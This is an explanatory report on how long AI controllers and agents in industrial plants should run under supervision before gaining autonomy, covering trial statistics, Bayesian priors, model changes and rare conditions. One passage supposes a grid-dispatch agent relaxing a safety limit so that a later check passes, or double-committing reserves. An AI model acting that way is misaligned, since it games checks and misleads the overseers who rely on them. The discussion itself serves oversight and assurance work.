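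The confidence level should depend on how serious and how reversible a mistake would be. A trial that must show a rate of fewer than six events a year, with no events allowed during the trial, lasts 3.2 months at 80% confidence, 4.6 at 90%, 6.0 at 95% and 9.2 at 99%. DOT&E sets no default for the risks a test may carry and wants each programme to justify its own.

To calculate the exposure, let $\lambda$ be the tolerable rate and $c$ the number of events that the plant will allow during the trial. At 95% confidence, the plant finds the number $m$ for which

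$$\sum_{k=0}^{c} \frac{e^{-m} m^k}{k!} = 0.05$$

and runs the trial for $T = m/\lambda$. The sum is the chance that a controller with exactly the tolerable rate would have $c$ events or fewer, and so pass by luck. For $c = 0$ the formula gives $m = 3.0$, which is the rule of three.

This calculation assumes a constant rate, so engineers should finish improving the controller before the trial starts. *Duane plots*, part of a statistics handbook from the US standards institute NIST, describes a system that failed eight times in 1,500 hours while engineers were improving it, an average of one failure every 187 hours. The gaps between failures were growing, and a fitted trend put the average gap at 333 hours by the end. The 187-hour average therefore understates how reliable the system had become, but the 333-hour figure depends on the trend line being right.

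### Allowing a few events

A zero-event trial is the shortest that can support a given claim, but the most likely to fail a good system. All the plans in this table give a controller with six events a year a 5% chance of passing, but they differ in how likely a better controller is to pass.

| Events allowed | Length of trial | Chance of passing at 1 event a year | Chance of passing at 2 events a year |
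|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 months | 61% | 37% |
| 1 | 9.5 months | 81% | 53% |
| 2 | 12.6 months | 91% | 65% |
| 3 | 15.5 months | 96% | 74% |

Under the zero-event plan, the controller fails the trial after a single unlucky day. A longer trial gives the plant enough data to distinguish bad luck from a high rate of events. NIST recommends raising the number of allowed failures until the test becomes unacceptably long. In one of its examples, a factory has two months, or about 1,300 running hours, to decide whether a new tool averages at least 400 hours between failures. At 80% confidence, a test that allows one failure takes about 1,200 hours, so it is the best plan that fits in the time available.

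The number of events to allow depends on how far apart the event rates of good and unacceptable systems are. The table compares one event a year with six, but SaRS's *Reliability Demonstration Plans*, a chapter of a British defence manual, reports that a ratio of two is common in practice. Systems that close are much harder to tell apart. In DOT&E's figures for a vehicle, a test that allows one failure takes 7,780 miles and has a 58% chance of rejecting a system twice as reliable as required. A test that allows five failures takes 18,550 miles and still has a 32% chance of rejecting it.

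*Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses Waymo's disengagement reports from California to compare test plans that allow between 0 and 50 disengagements. Under every plan, a system that passed had at most an 8.6% chance of being unacceptable. With no disengagements allowed, about a quarter of tests would end in a pass, and about 31% of the systems that failed would be good. With 21 allowed, about three quarters would pass and fewer than 10% of the systems that failed would be good, but the test would take 1,302 vehicle-days. The plans need to allow so many disengagements because the good and unacceptable rates were close together, at 0.013 and 0.016 per vehicle-day. A plant that can accept a wider gap between the two rates can use a test that allows far fewer events.

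An allowed event still needs an investigation, as an engine shutdown does under the ETOPS rules. FDA's *Guide to Inspections of High Purity Water Systems* (1993) takes a similar approach to bacteria in the purified water that drug factories use. Its limits are not pass/fail, but a firm that exceeds one must find the cause, correct it and assess the products it made with the water.

Severe events should keep a limit of zero. If the controller causes the column to release flammable vapour, the trial should stop, even if the plan allows two events. Meeting this limit doesn't prove that severe events are rare, since a year without one is still consistent with a rate of up to three a year. A good controller is unlikely to fail the trial because of the limit. One that causes a severe event every 20 years on average has only a 5% chance of doing so during a 12.6-month trial.

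### Deciding as the evidence arrives

A fixed plan can waste time. If the plant chose the two-event plan, a controller that has had no events by month nine still cannot pass until month 12.6. Managers will be tempted to pass it early because it has already met the zero-event plan.

A plant shouldn't give a controller several ways to pass, because each extra chance makes a lucky pass more likely. If the plant passes a controller as soon as it meets any of the four plans in the table, a controller with six events a year has an 11% chance of passing, rather than 5%. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) proves a similar result for software that generates answers, checks them and releases one once its score looks significant. It compares this to "p-hacking", in which researchers keep analysing data until they get a significant result.

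The same problem arises when a plant extends its trial after every event, as Littlewood and Wright's totals would allow. Under a classical calculation, the confidence falls below 95%. A Bayesian calculation doesn't depend on why the trial stopped, but the plant then has to justify its prior.

Sequential testing lets the plant decide early without this error. Abraham Wald's method, published in 1945, compares how well two rates explain the record so far. For a good rate of one event a year and an unacceptable rate of six, the record after $t$ years with $k$ events favours the unacceptable rate by a factor of

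$$6^k e^{-5t}$$

Each event multiplies this factor by six, and each quiet month reduces it by about a third. The plant passes the controller when the factor falls low enough and fails it when the factor rises high enough. To hold the chance of passing an unacceptable controller near 5% and keep the chance of failing a good one below 10%, the plant can use limits of 0.056 and 9.5, which give these rules:

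| Events so far | Fail if they all happen within | Pass when the run reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cannot fail yet | 6.9 months |
| 1 | Cannot fail yet | 11.2 months |
| 2 | 3.2 months | 15.5 months |
| 3 | 7.5 months | 19.8 months |

A controller that averages one event a year passes this test about 94% of the time, slightly more often than under the two-event plan. The test takes just under ten months on average instead of 12.6, and more than half of such controllers pass at 6.9 months, having had no events.

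Sequential tests are more complex to run than fixed ones. Nobody can promise a finish date, which makes it hard to plan staffing, and a controller that is neither clearly good nor clearly bad can take a long time to test. The plant must also find out about each event quickly, because a laboratory result that arrives three weeks late could overturn a pass. SaRS reproduces a standard sequential plan for a ratio of two, with risks that were meant to be 10% but are nearer 13%. The plan has a maximum length because a sequential test could otherwise go on indefinitely. Applied to a tolerable rate of six events a year, it could pass an event-free controller after 8.8 months, but it could also run for 41 months, several months longer than a comparable fixed plan. IEC 61124 includes both kinds of plan, so a plant doesn't have to design its own.

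Wald's method requires the plant to fix its stopping rule in advance. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) applies newer methods that remain valid whenever the tester stops. They can be understood as a bet against the claim that the controller has at least six events a year. The plant starts with an imaginary \$1 and bets at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly six. If the claim is true, the chance of ever reaching \$20 is at most 5%, however often the plant checks its winnings. With bets designed for a controller that has one event a year, a clean run reaches \$20 after 7.2 months. The freedom to stop at any time therefore adds about five weeks to the fixed six-month plan.

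### Pooling several units

A company with several similar units can collect exposure faster. Six columns that each run for six months give three years of exposure. If none has an event, the upper bound is one event per column per year, compared with six if only one column had run. NIST treats one tool running for 1,000 hours as equivalent to ten tools running for 100 hours each, provided the failure rate is constant.

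The units also have to be alike. Strictly, the six clean columns show only that the whole group has fewer than six events a year. One column could have almost all of those events, perhaps because its feed is dirtier, and an average of one a year would understate its rate. DOT&E similarly warns testers against pooling and averaging data from different tests, because test conditions may have differed.

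Pooling also gives false confidence if units fail together. Suppose the main danger is a dip in the electricity supply, which upsets every controller on the site at once. Running six columns for six months would then test only six months of supply, so the upper bound on harmful dips would stay at six a year, and each dip would spoil the product of all six columns. Copies of a software agent carry a similar risk, because a misleading instruction could fool all of them. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* rejects the assumption that the agents in a combined system fail independently, and its experiment measures how far agents fail together when they share a model.

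A company should report results for each unit as well as the total. If several events have the same cause and happen at the same time, it should count them as one when estimating how often that cause occurs, but still count all the damage when deciding whether that rate is tolerable.

### What the calendar adds

The formula counts all hours equally, so 26 columns could accumulate six months of exposure in one week in February. The plant therefore also needs a minimum calendar time, like the two years in the railway standard.

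Seasonal changes are the most obvious reason to make the period a full year. The FDA guide describes three phases for validating a water system. The firm first samples the water daily for two to four weeks while it develops its operating procedures. It then repeats the sampling for the same length of time to show that the procedures work. Validation is complete only when the firm has a full year of data, because the quality of the incoming water varies with the seasons. In the north-eastern United States, for example, certain bacteria have increased in spring. The firm may have weeks of good results before then, but more samples from the same month would not show how the system performs in other seasons. Similar reasoning supports a year-long period for a column exposed to the weather, whichever confidence level the plant chose.

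Feedstock changes may not follow the seasons. If a plant switches supplier twice a year on average, at random times, a six-month trial has a 37% chance of including no switch, and a full-year trial has a 14% chance. The FDA guide mentions events that are even harder to schedule, such as a fire that draws down the water mains and sends contaminated water to the factory.

Shutdowns and restarts can reveal faults that steady running hides. In one water system in the FDA guide, about 50 litres of water remained in a condenser at start-up, possibly after standing there all weekend, and investigators believed it caused unacceptable contamination. An AI controller that has run only in steady operation may not control a cold column well. Maintenance can also change the controller's inputs, because a technician may replace a sensor with one that reads slightly differently. The trial should therefore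 continue through at least one planned shutdown and the restart afterwards.

The engineers who installed the controller may know which problems to watch for, so a trial that ends before any of them leave gives little evidence of how their successors will cope. In its guidance on tests of sterile filling lines, the FDA asks firms to include activities from each shift and from the changeover between shifts. A plant could similarly require the trial to cover every crew, including those who work nights and holidays.

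It helps to list these conditions and end the trial only when the controller has accumulated the required exposure and encountered every condition. If a condition hasn't occurred, the plant can extend the trial, test the condition deliberately or exclude it from the permission. Planned stops also lengthen the trial, so a controller that is in charge 90% of the time needs 6.7 months to accumulate six months of exposure.

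If the seasons require a year anyway, the zero-event plan loses its main advantage, a shorter period. The one-event plan needs only 9.5 months of exposure, so it fits within the year, and extending the period to about three weeks past the year would allow two events. A plant should require zero events over the full year only if it needs to support the stronger claim of fewer than three events a year.

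### When a shorter period is enough

The cost of waiting depends on what the AI does during the trial. If it already controls the column, the plant gets the steam savings from the first day and pays mainly for the operator's time. In the example with savings of \$120,000 a year, choosing the two-event plan over the zero-event plan delays those savings by 6.6 months, which costs \$66,000. If the AI only makes recommendations until it passes, the plant may also lose much of the benefit of better control.

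Drug regulators take the harm from delay into account. Manufacturers normally complete their first validation batches before selling a product, but in a shortage the FDA would consider letting them distribute batches while validation continues, if they test each batch more extensively. A plant could similarly run a shorter trial and then check its product more closely.

Supervision also introduces errors. An operator who takes over unnecessarily may run the column worse than the controller would have. Attention tends to fade during a long quiet period, so watching probably reveals less in the tenth month than in the first, which makes extending a trial a poor way to compensate for weak supervision.

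For a reversible task that can do little harm, a few weeks may be enough. Suppose a software agent assigns routine maintenance jobs to technicians, and a wrong assignment wastes ten minutes of someone's time. If the plant tolerates errors in 2% of assignments and accepts 90% confidence, it needs 114 correct assignments in a row, which an agent handling 20 a day would complete in six working days. The plant might extend the trial to four weeks to include every shift and a month-end. It has little reason to wait six months, because it can keep checking a sample of assignments afterwards and withdraw the permission if errors increase.

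## Can evidence from earlier phases, other sites or older versions count?

Earlier evidence can count, and in a favourable case it cuts a six-month trial to less than two months. But the plant first has to state how much confidence that evidence justifies, and the trial will be too short if the plant overstates it.

### How much depends on the starting belief

Without other evidence, six clean months support only short-term predictions. The formula $T/(T+s)$ gives a 50% chance that a clean run will last as long again, but only a 9% chance that six clean months will be followed by five clean years.

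*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses this result to argue against claims of very high reliability, such as the claim that an airliner system will fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. For an assessor with no other evidence to give software a 50% chance of running for a billion hours without failing, it must already have run that long without failing, which would take about 114,000 years.

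Most assessors do have other evidence, so Littlewood and Strigini also give a general version:

$$P(\text{clean for a further } s) = \left(\frac{b+T}{b+T+s}\right)^a$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ describe what the assessor believed before the run. If $a = 1$, that belief has the same effect as $b$ hours of clean running. Setting $b$ to zero as well gives the simpler formula.

Suppose a plant's simulations and design reviews justify as much confidence as five clean years of operation would. Before the trial, its engineers would put the chance of six clean months at 91%. After six clean months, they would put the chance of six more at 92%, and their estimate for a clean next five years would have risen from 50% to 52%. These predictions are much more useful than 9%, but almost all the confidence comes from the starting belief. The trial could still have counted against the controller, because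 a single event would have cut the five-year figure to 27%.

Littlewood and Strigini make the same point with a system that should have even odds of lasting a million hours. An assessor who can test it for only a thousand hours must essentially believe already that it has those odds.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The general formula needs a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few engineers could defend one. They might be able to justify "we are 80% sure that fewer than one batch in 1,000 fails", but not how the remaining 20% is spread over worse rates. Zhao and colleagues warn that with few or no failures on record, the conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions used to complete the prior.

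Conservative Bayesian inference avoids those assumptions. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, gave an early version for an expert who is confident of a claim but not certain of it. The method has three steps:

1. State only the beliefs that the available evidence can justify.
2. Among all the priors that fit those beliefs, find the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.
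3. Update that prior on the operating record.

Zhao and colleagues apply it to driverless cars. The assessor wants to be 95% sure that the cars cause no more deaths than human drivers, which means at most 1.09 per 100 million miles. The manufacturer aimed to make them 100 times safer than that. The assessor is 90% confident that the manufacturer succeeded, based on evidence such as the verification of separate safety systems, but has no view about how unsafe the cars would be if it failed.

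The most pessimistic prior puts the 90% exactly at the manufacturer's target, because those are the good cars most likely to have a fatal crash. It puts the other 10% just above the human death rate, because cars that are only slightly too dangerous are the hardest to expose by driving them. The assessor therefore starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the cars are good enough and needs odds of 19 to 1. If $p$ is the human death rate and $\epsilon$ is the target, every mile without a death improves the odds slightly, and the number of miles needed is

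$$n = \frac{\ln(19/9)}{p - \epsilon} \approx 69 \text{ million}$$

The classical method needs 275 million, but an assessor who was only 10% confident at the start would need 476 million by this one.

The same calculation works for a column controller. Suppose the plant wants to be 95% sure that the controller has fewer than six events a year, and has some evidence that the rate is no more than one.

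| Confidence beforehand that the rate is at most one a year | Clean run needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 months |
| 50% | 7.1 months |
| 80% | 3.7 months |
| 90% | 1.8 months |

The classical trial lasts 6.0 months. This method would allow a shorter trial only if confidence at the start were above about 61%.

A period without events, however long, cannot support a stronger claim than the starting belief covers. With these beliefs, the plant could never claim fewer than one event a year, even after a decade without any. To do so, it would need further evidence about lower rates before the period began.

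The worst prior also depends on the question. A plant might calculate a bound on the event rate and then reuse the same prior to predict the average number of events. Zhao and colleagues show that such shortcuts produce overly optimistic results, even though each step looks cautious.

### After the first event

A starting belief that shortens a trial with no events can make the trial much longer if an event occurs. Suppose the plant in the last row of the table has one event, and the starting belief is that even the best possible controller would have one every hundred years. The plant would then need 14.3 months of operation in total instead of 1.8. A classical trial that allows one event takes 9.5 months.

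The reason is that the stated belief does not specify how good a good controller is. Under the most pessimistic assumption, good controllers have an event only once a century, so a controller that has just had one is probably bad. The plant can reduce this effect with evidence that good controllers also have occasional events.

The plant's log needs enough detail to support this reasoning. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that repeatedly decides whether to override a driverless car. The monitor can fail by intervening when it shouldn't or by missing a danger. As long as there are no failures, it makes no difference whether the log distinguishes the two types of failure.

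After a failure, the amount of further evidence an assessor needs can depend heavily on how much detail the log recorded. In one case, the monitor had made about 900 billion correct decisions before it failed. To regain the same confidence, the assessor needed about 10 trillion more correct decisions if the log recorded the type of failure, but about 10 billion if it recorded only that the monitor had failed.

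The vaguer log leads to a more favourable assessment because it omits a reason for doubt. If good monitors almost never miss a danger, a single miss suggests that this monitor isn't good. If the assessor can't rule out that good monitors never make one of the two errors, no amount of further running can restore the confidence lost after such an error.

Salako and Muhammad chose their reliability targets for illustration, so their figures in the trillions don't apply to a plant. Their lesson about logging still does, and a plant should record whether each event was a bad batch, an interlock trip or an odd valve movement, because it may be unable to reconstruct the type months later.

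### Where the starting belief can come from

Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be good after long use. Failure-free running in simulation can then raise that figure, as can a period in shadow mode, in which the AI system makes decisions that staff compare with their own but don't carry out. However, a plant mustn't count the same evidence twice. If it used 2,000 hours of shadow running to justify its 90% figure, it can't also count those hours towards the trial.

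Experience with earlier products often says less than a supplier might hope. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all $n$ previous projects. If the assessor starts with no opinion about the method, the chance that it succeeds next time is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

A supplier whose three previous controllers all turned out well would get 80%, which would shorten the trial in the column example to 3.7 months. Even ten successes out of ten would give only 92%.

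These figures depend on the assumption that the projects are alike and independent, which Littlewood and Strigini consider optimistic. They asked whether experience of building an automatic landing system should count towards a fly-by-wire system, and found no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. The AI controllers in Yokkaichi and Fadhili raise the same problem because they share a learning algorithm but control different processes. The Yokkaichi record helps show that the algorithm can control a real process, but it provides very little evidence of how often the controllers at Fadhili will need help.

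Identical software can behave differently at different sites. Littlewood and Strigini call it a truism that an operating system's reliability varies greatly from one site to another, because each site uses it differently. Before a plant counts another site's record, it should compare that site's feed, weather, equipment and way of working with its own. It should also ask the supplier for a list of every site that tried the controller, including those that gave up on it. If the three successes came from five attempts, the 80% figure is far too high.

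An approval process can also be wrong about a system. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of thorough assessments that failed badly. A certificate therefore justifies raising the starting confidence, but not to 100%.

### Earning confidence in stages

An organisation can use a short trial to justify a longer one, which limits the possible harm while it still knows little about the system. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives this common practice a mathematical basis. It uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how confident an operator can be of running without a mishap for a limited period. As the record of safe operation grows, the operator can extend that period or run the system on a larger scale.

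Suppose the event is a release of flammable vapour. The plant's engineers are 90% sure, from design reviews and simulation, that the controller has no fault that could cause one. They don't know how often a release would happen if it does have such a fault, so before the controller has run at all, the chance of a release in the first month could be as high as 10%. They therefore keep an operator at the controls and run the column well inside its limits.

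After one clean month, the chance of a release in the second month is at most 2.6%, even on the most pessimistic assumption about the faulty controllers. A fault that causes frequent releases would probably have caused one already, and a fault that causes very rare ones is unlikely to cause one in the next month. The same 2.6% limit covers the next two months after two clean months, and the next four after four, so the plant can double the record at each stage without raising the limit. If the plant can accept only a 1% chance of a release per stage, each stage can be only about 29% as long as the record before it.

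The limit comes mainly from the initial 10% doubt. If the plant could justify 99% confidence that the controller is free of dangerous faults, the 2.6% would fall to about 0.25%. The plant can't use the method without some justified confidence of this kind, because a few clean weeks don't rule out a release in the next few.

Even 0.25% is too high for a release that could kill someone, so the interlocks have to stay in place. Staging works better for damage that a plant could tolerate once but not repeatedly.

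Strigini (2025), in slides for a workshop on dependable computing, uses airliners to illustrate the belief behind this approach. Suppose 90% of newly certified models have an accident on at most one flight in 10 million, but the other 10% have one on one flight in 100. A passenger who knows only that a model is new faces a risk of about one in 1,000, almost all of it from the 10% chance that the certification was wrong. That risk falls as the model completes more flights without accidents or surprises.

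### Three rules for dealing with change

The system and its operating conditions are likely to change during a long trial. Engineers may retrain the model, rewrite an agent's instructions or give it a new tool, and the plant may buy a different feedstock. The plant could restart the trial period after every change, carry over part of the record, or treat changes differently according to their likely effect.

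#### Restarting the clock

Restarting is the simplest rule and the closest to "proven in use", which requires an unchanged product. There is also a good argument for it because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, a bad fix can make software worse without limit, and the only way to be confident in a fix seems to be to run the software for a long time afterwards.

Successful fixes usually improve reliability less as testing continues. In one command and control system, engineers removed faults as they found them. The average time to the next failure was 289 units of running time by the 40th failure and 1,054 by the 130th. Making the system 3.6 times as reliable took almost 12 times as much testing, because the engineers had already removed the faults that caused frequent failures.

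A full restart throws away relevant evidence and gives engineers a reason to postpone changes. If someone finds a security hole on day 150, the plant would lose five months of progress by installing the patch.

#### Carrying over part of the record

To carry over part of the record, the plant has to say how sure it is that the new version is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues extend conservative Bayesian inference to this case. In their driverless-car example, the old version has driven the required 69 million miles without a death.

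If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, it needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is far more than the old version needed from the start, because the assessor had stronger prior support for the old version. They were 90% confident that it had met a very demanding target, but they believe only that the new one is probably no worse.

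The same method gives these figures for a column controller whose old version had six clean months. As before, the plant was 90% sure at the start that the old version had at most one event a year. It now wants to be 95% sure that the new version has fewer than six events a year.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean running needed |
|---|---|
| 99% | None |
| 95% | 1.7 months |
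| 90% | 3.4 months |
| 80% | 5.3 months |

If the plant could directly justify the same 90% belief about the new version, it would need 1.8 months and could ignore the old record. So the old record only helps much when the plant is very sure the change did no harm.

A longer clean record for the old version can even count against the new one, an effect Zhao and colleagues call "too good to be true". If the old controller had run for two clean years, the figure in the 90% row would rise from 3.4 to 6.9 months. Two years without an event is better than the plant expected, and the pessimistic explanation is that the old version was exceptionally good and the new one has lost what made it good.

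In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) apply similar reasoning to a car that stays the same while its surroundings change. They criticise the usual practice of reusing either all of the old evidence or none of it. In their example, a car has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. They find that 1,000 failure-free traffic scenarios from autumn and winter can replace about 120 from spring and summer.

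That exchange rate of roughly eight to one depends on several assumptions:

- The assessor is 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000.
- The claim is that it fails in at most one in 1,000.
- The assessor is 90% confident that spring and summer are no harder for the car. Difficult scenarios make up 9% of driving then, compared with 14% in the colder months.
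- The car's software and hardware do not change.

The benefit of more winter scenarios also levels off, so a million of them wouldn't replace 120,000 summer ones. The example moves from harder to easier conditions, and operating a column only through a mild summer couldn't justify the same confidence about winter. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates for future work, so a plant can't use the eight-to-one rate for a retrained model. They also omit the proof of their theorem, and I would be wary of building a rule on a single worked example.

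#### Classifying changes by their effect

Calculating a separate confidence for every change would take a lot of work, so a plant will probably need categories. California's regulators do something similar when they ask for half the original test miles after certain changes. Zhao and colleagues count a new software architecture or a thoroughly retrained component as significant. They think smaller changes can leave the overall failure rate roughly constant if a separate, simpler safety system catches most failures. A set of categories for industrial AI might look like this:

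| Change | Why it matters | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| New layout for reports that the AI never reads | Cannot affect its decisions | Keep the whole record |
| Replacement sensor of the same type | May read slightly differently | Pause the clock, check the readings, then resume |
| New feedstock | The controller is the same but faces new conditions | Keep the record for the old feed and test the new one separately |
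| New tool for an agent | Allows actions that it has never taken | Restart for tasks that could use the tool |
| New prompt (the agent's standing instructions) | May alter any decision | Restart, or replay old cases to justify carrying over part of the record |
| Retrained or replaced model | May alter every decision | Restart, unless strong evidence shows that it is no worse |

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. One sentence added to a prompt could change how an agent handles every request, while thousands of new lines in a reporting program might change nothing. The people who want the trial to finish shouldn't classify the changes, for the same reason they shouldn't decide which interventions were needed.

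A change can also go wrong during installation. Careful testing of a new controller doesn't help if a technician loads last month's version by mistake. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote template safety arguments for Dstl, the British defence laboratory, that cover systems with machine-learning components. Their argument for changes has to show that the agreed change is adequate, that staff implement and deploy it correctly, and that the infrastructure for making changes is itself sound.

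### Does a hosted language model last six months?

Many agents use a language model that another company runs on its own computers. The plant then can't prevent all changes, because the provider decides how long each version stays available.

OpenAI publishes a retirement schedule for the models in its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses them. Many of these models have dated versions, called snapshots. The time between the date in a snapshot's name and its planned shutdown shows roughly how long it lasts.

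| Snapshot | Planned API shutdown | Approximate time between |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months |
| GPT-4.1, 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 months |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5.1, 13 November 2025 | 1 April 2027 | 17 months |
| GPT-5.4 nano, 17 March 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 12 months |

All of these outlast a six-month trial if the plant starts the trial early enough. The schedule lists only models OpenAI has decided to retire, so it may make the typical lifetime look shorter than it is.

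The harder problem is replacing the model after the trial. A plant that spent two months connecting GPT-5 to its systems and six months testing it would have about eight months of use before the shutdown. OpenAI announced on 11 June 2026 that it would retire the model exactly six months later. If the plant began a six-month trial of the replacement that day and nothing went wrong, the trial would end on the day GPT-5 was shut down. If it first needed two months to connect the new model, people would have to supervise the work again for two months after the shutdown.

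Six months is also the longest notice that OpenAI guarantees. The minimum is three months for specialised versions of its models and can be as little as two weeks for previews. OpenAI advises businesses not to rely on previews for critical work unless they can switch quickly. OpenAI may shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons.

A model can be retired from a product without being retired from the API. Tech Digest's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o and other older ChatGPT models in February 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice. The decision did not affect the API, where the GPT-4o snapshots have a shutdown date 11 months later.

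A plant should record the exact model version its agent uses, because even "GPT-4o in the API" can refer to more than one. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* covers chatgpt-4o-latest, which had no dated snapshot and a much earlier retirement date than the dated GPT-4o snapshots.

A plant's agent could also change in the middle of a trial, without anyone at the plant touching it, if it uses an undated model name and the provider points that name at a new model. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked whether the name "gpt-5-mini" would keep working after its snapshot shut down, and which model it would then point to. OpenAI's schedule now lists the same shutdown date for the name and the snapshot.

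A plant can keep the same version of a model for years if the weights are downloadable and it runs the model on its own computers. OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. Either option lets the plant finish a trial before it has to switch.

The trial's log is still useful when the plant switches to a new model. OpenAI recommends running representative requests through the old and new models and comparing the results before switching. The plant could replay the requests from its six-month trial and have staff check the new model's answers. As with batches, if the new model gave no bad answers to 299 randomly chosen requests, that would support a claim that fewer than 1% of its answers are bad. Replay works less well when an agent takes many steps, because a different first step leads to a situation that the old log doesn't contain.

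## Which failures can a long clean run miss?

A long clean run can miss failures that occur only in rare conditions, develop slowly or affect several units at once. It can also miss failures that the supervisor was preventing, which appear only after the supervisor leaves.

### Rare conditions

A condition that arises at random once every two years on average has a 78% chance of not occurring during a six-month run. For a distillation column, this might be a loss of cooling water or an unusual impurity in the feed. A clean run without the condition gives no direct evidence of how the controller would handle it.

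Even when the condition occurs, the run may contain very little of it. Suppose the column spends 1% of its hours starting up. Six months then include about 44 hours of start-up, and a clean record rules out only start-up failure rates above about one per 15 hours. If each start-up takes 15 hours, the run contains about three of them. A controller that fails in 63% of start-ups would still have a 5% chance of completing all three without a failure.

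Start-ups are also when many accidents happen. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *Safety Digest* cites an industry body's finding that process safety incidents occur five times more often during start-up than during normal operation. It also cites a 2010 study in which start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events accounted for half of refining incidents. If such events filled 2% of a refinery's hours, the incident rate during them would be 49 times the rate in steady running. These figures describe plants in general, not plants under AI control, but they suggest that six months of steady running leave out the periods when many incidents happen.

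In one of the board's cases, a distillation column in Pascagoula, Mississippi, exploded in 2002 after five weeks out of use. Staff thought they had isolated it, but steam leaking through valves heated the 1,200 gallons of chemical left inside until it decomposed. An AI controller for that column would presumably have been off, so its intervention log would have stayed empty. In another case, two workers died in West Virginia in 2008 when a vessel exploded during a restart. The plant had just upgraded its control system, and the board found that operators had too little training on the new one.

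Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that in truly new conditions, AI systems in critical infrastructure may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. They add that people also make worse decisions in a crisis, because stress and too much information narrow their attention. A human operator therefore might not have handled the rare condition well either.

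### A promotion rule based on rare conditions

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A-CPES*, propose a framework for AI agents that would take over some of electricity dispatchers' work, such as deciding what to do when no schedule satisfies every constraint on the grid. Zhang and colleagues object to clean runs as a test because an agent earns its autonomy in normal conditions, although it needs that autonomy in rare ones. They therefore want evidence for promotion to come from rare conditions rather than accumulated running hours, and they want people to revalidate the agent's level of autonomy whenever its memory or tools change.

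| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence required for promotion |
|---|---|---|
| A1, read-only | Retrieve information within set limits | Complete labels showing where information came from; records that people can replay |
| A2, advisory | Also advise on approved kinds of problem | An explanation of why people accepted or rejected its advice |
| A3, bounded orchestration | Also propose which constraints to relax, from an approved set, without carrying out the change | Choices that reflect the physical importance of each constraint, under rare conditions |
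| A4, bounded loop | Also act within approved limits and make a limited amount of commitments to others | Compliance at every step, not only at the end; no conflicting commitments |
| A5, supervised | Use all of these permissions in full | Records of drills in which people took over, across rare conditions |

The proposal has no field results. Zhang and colleagues write that the few existing prototypes in energy act only on simulators, and they present their list of likely failures as predictions. The table also gives no minimum number of rare events and mentions rare conditions only at levels A3 and A5.

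The requirements for A3 and A4 are useful because they cover failures that could go unnoticed during a clean run. If no schedule satisfies every constraint, an agent might relax a safety limit to produce one, and a later check that uses the relaxed limit will pass. An agent might also carry out a series of switching operations that ends safely but overloads a line partway through. Or it might promise the same reserve capacity to two parties, which causes no trouble until both need it at the same time.

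A good reply to the argument for testing rare conditions is that somebody has to think of a condition before they can test it, while real operation also exposes problems nobody listed. In *Addressing the Problem of Poor Gas Leak Detection Rates*, Hilditch and McNay compare simulated and real gas leaks on offshore platforms. In the simulations, the detectors found 62 of 64 leaks, or 97%. On UK platforms between 1992 and 2015, fixed detectors missed almost half of the 2,619 recorded releases.

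Part of the explanation may be that the simulations placed detectors about five metres apart, as traditional guidance recommends. Hilditch and McNay examined 27 real layouts and found that fewer than half followed this approach. The weather offshore may also have been harsher than in the simulations. Simulating more leaks might never have revealed that the real platforms had different layouts. But the contrast emerged from more than two decades of records across a whole industry. One platform running for six months would probably have had too few leaks to show it.

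A longer run is more likely to include rare conditions. A four-year run has only a 14% chance of missing a condition that arises once in two years on average. The controller in Yokkaichi has now operated for more than four years, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored. It handled daily changes in feedstock composition during its first year and has since continued through regular shutdowns.

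Long runs and tests of rare conditions find different problems, so a plant needs both. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) combines them in a proposal for AI agents that analyse satellite images in emergencies. After an initial benchmark stage, an agent would have to reproduce the results of past emergencies closely enough. It would later have to work under supervision for a set period and have few of its outputs rejected by quality control. No agent has formally passed even the benchmark stage, because no benchmark reports both how consistently an agent succeeds and whether it declines to answer when it should.

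### Why successive hours are not separate trials

The Poisson formula treats each hour as an independent chance to fail. In a steady plant, the feed, weather and settings at ten o'clock are usually much the same as at nine, so a controller that copes at nine will probably cope at ten, and one that fails at nine may keep failing.

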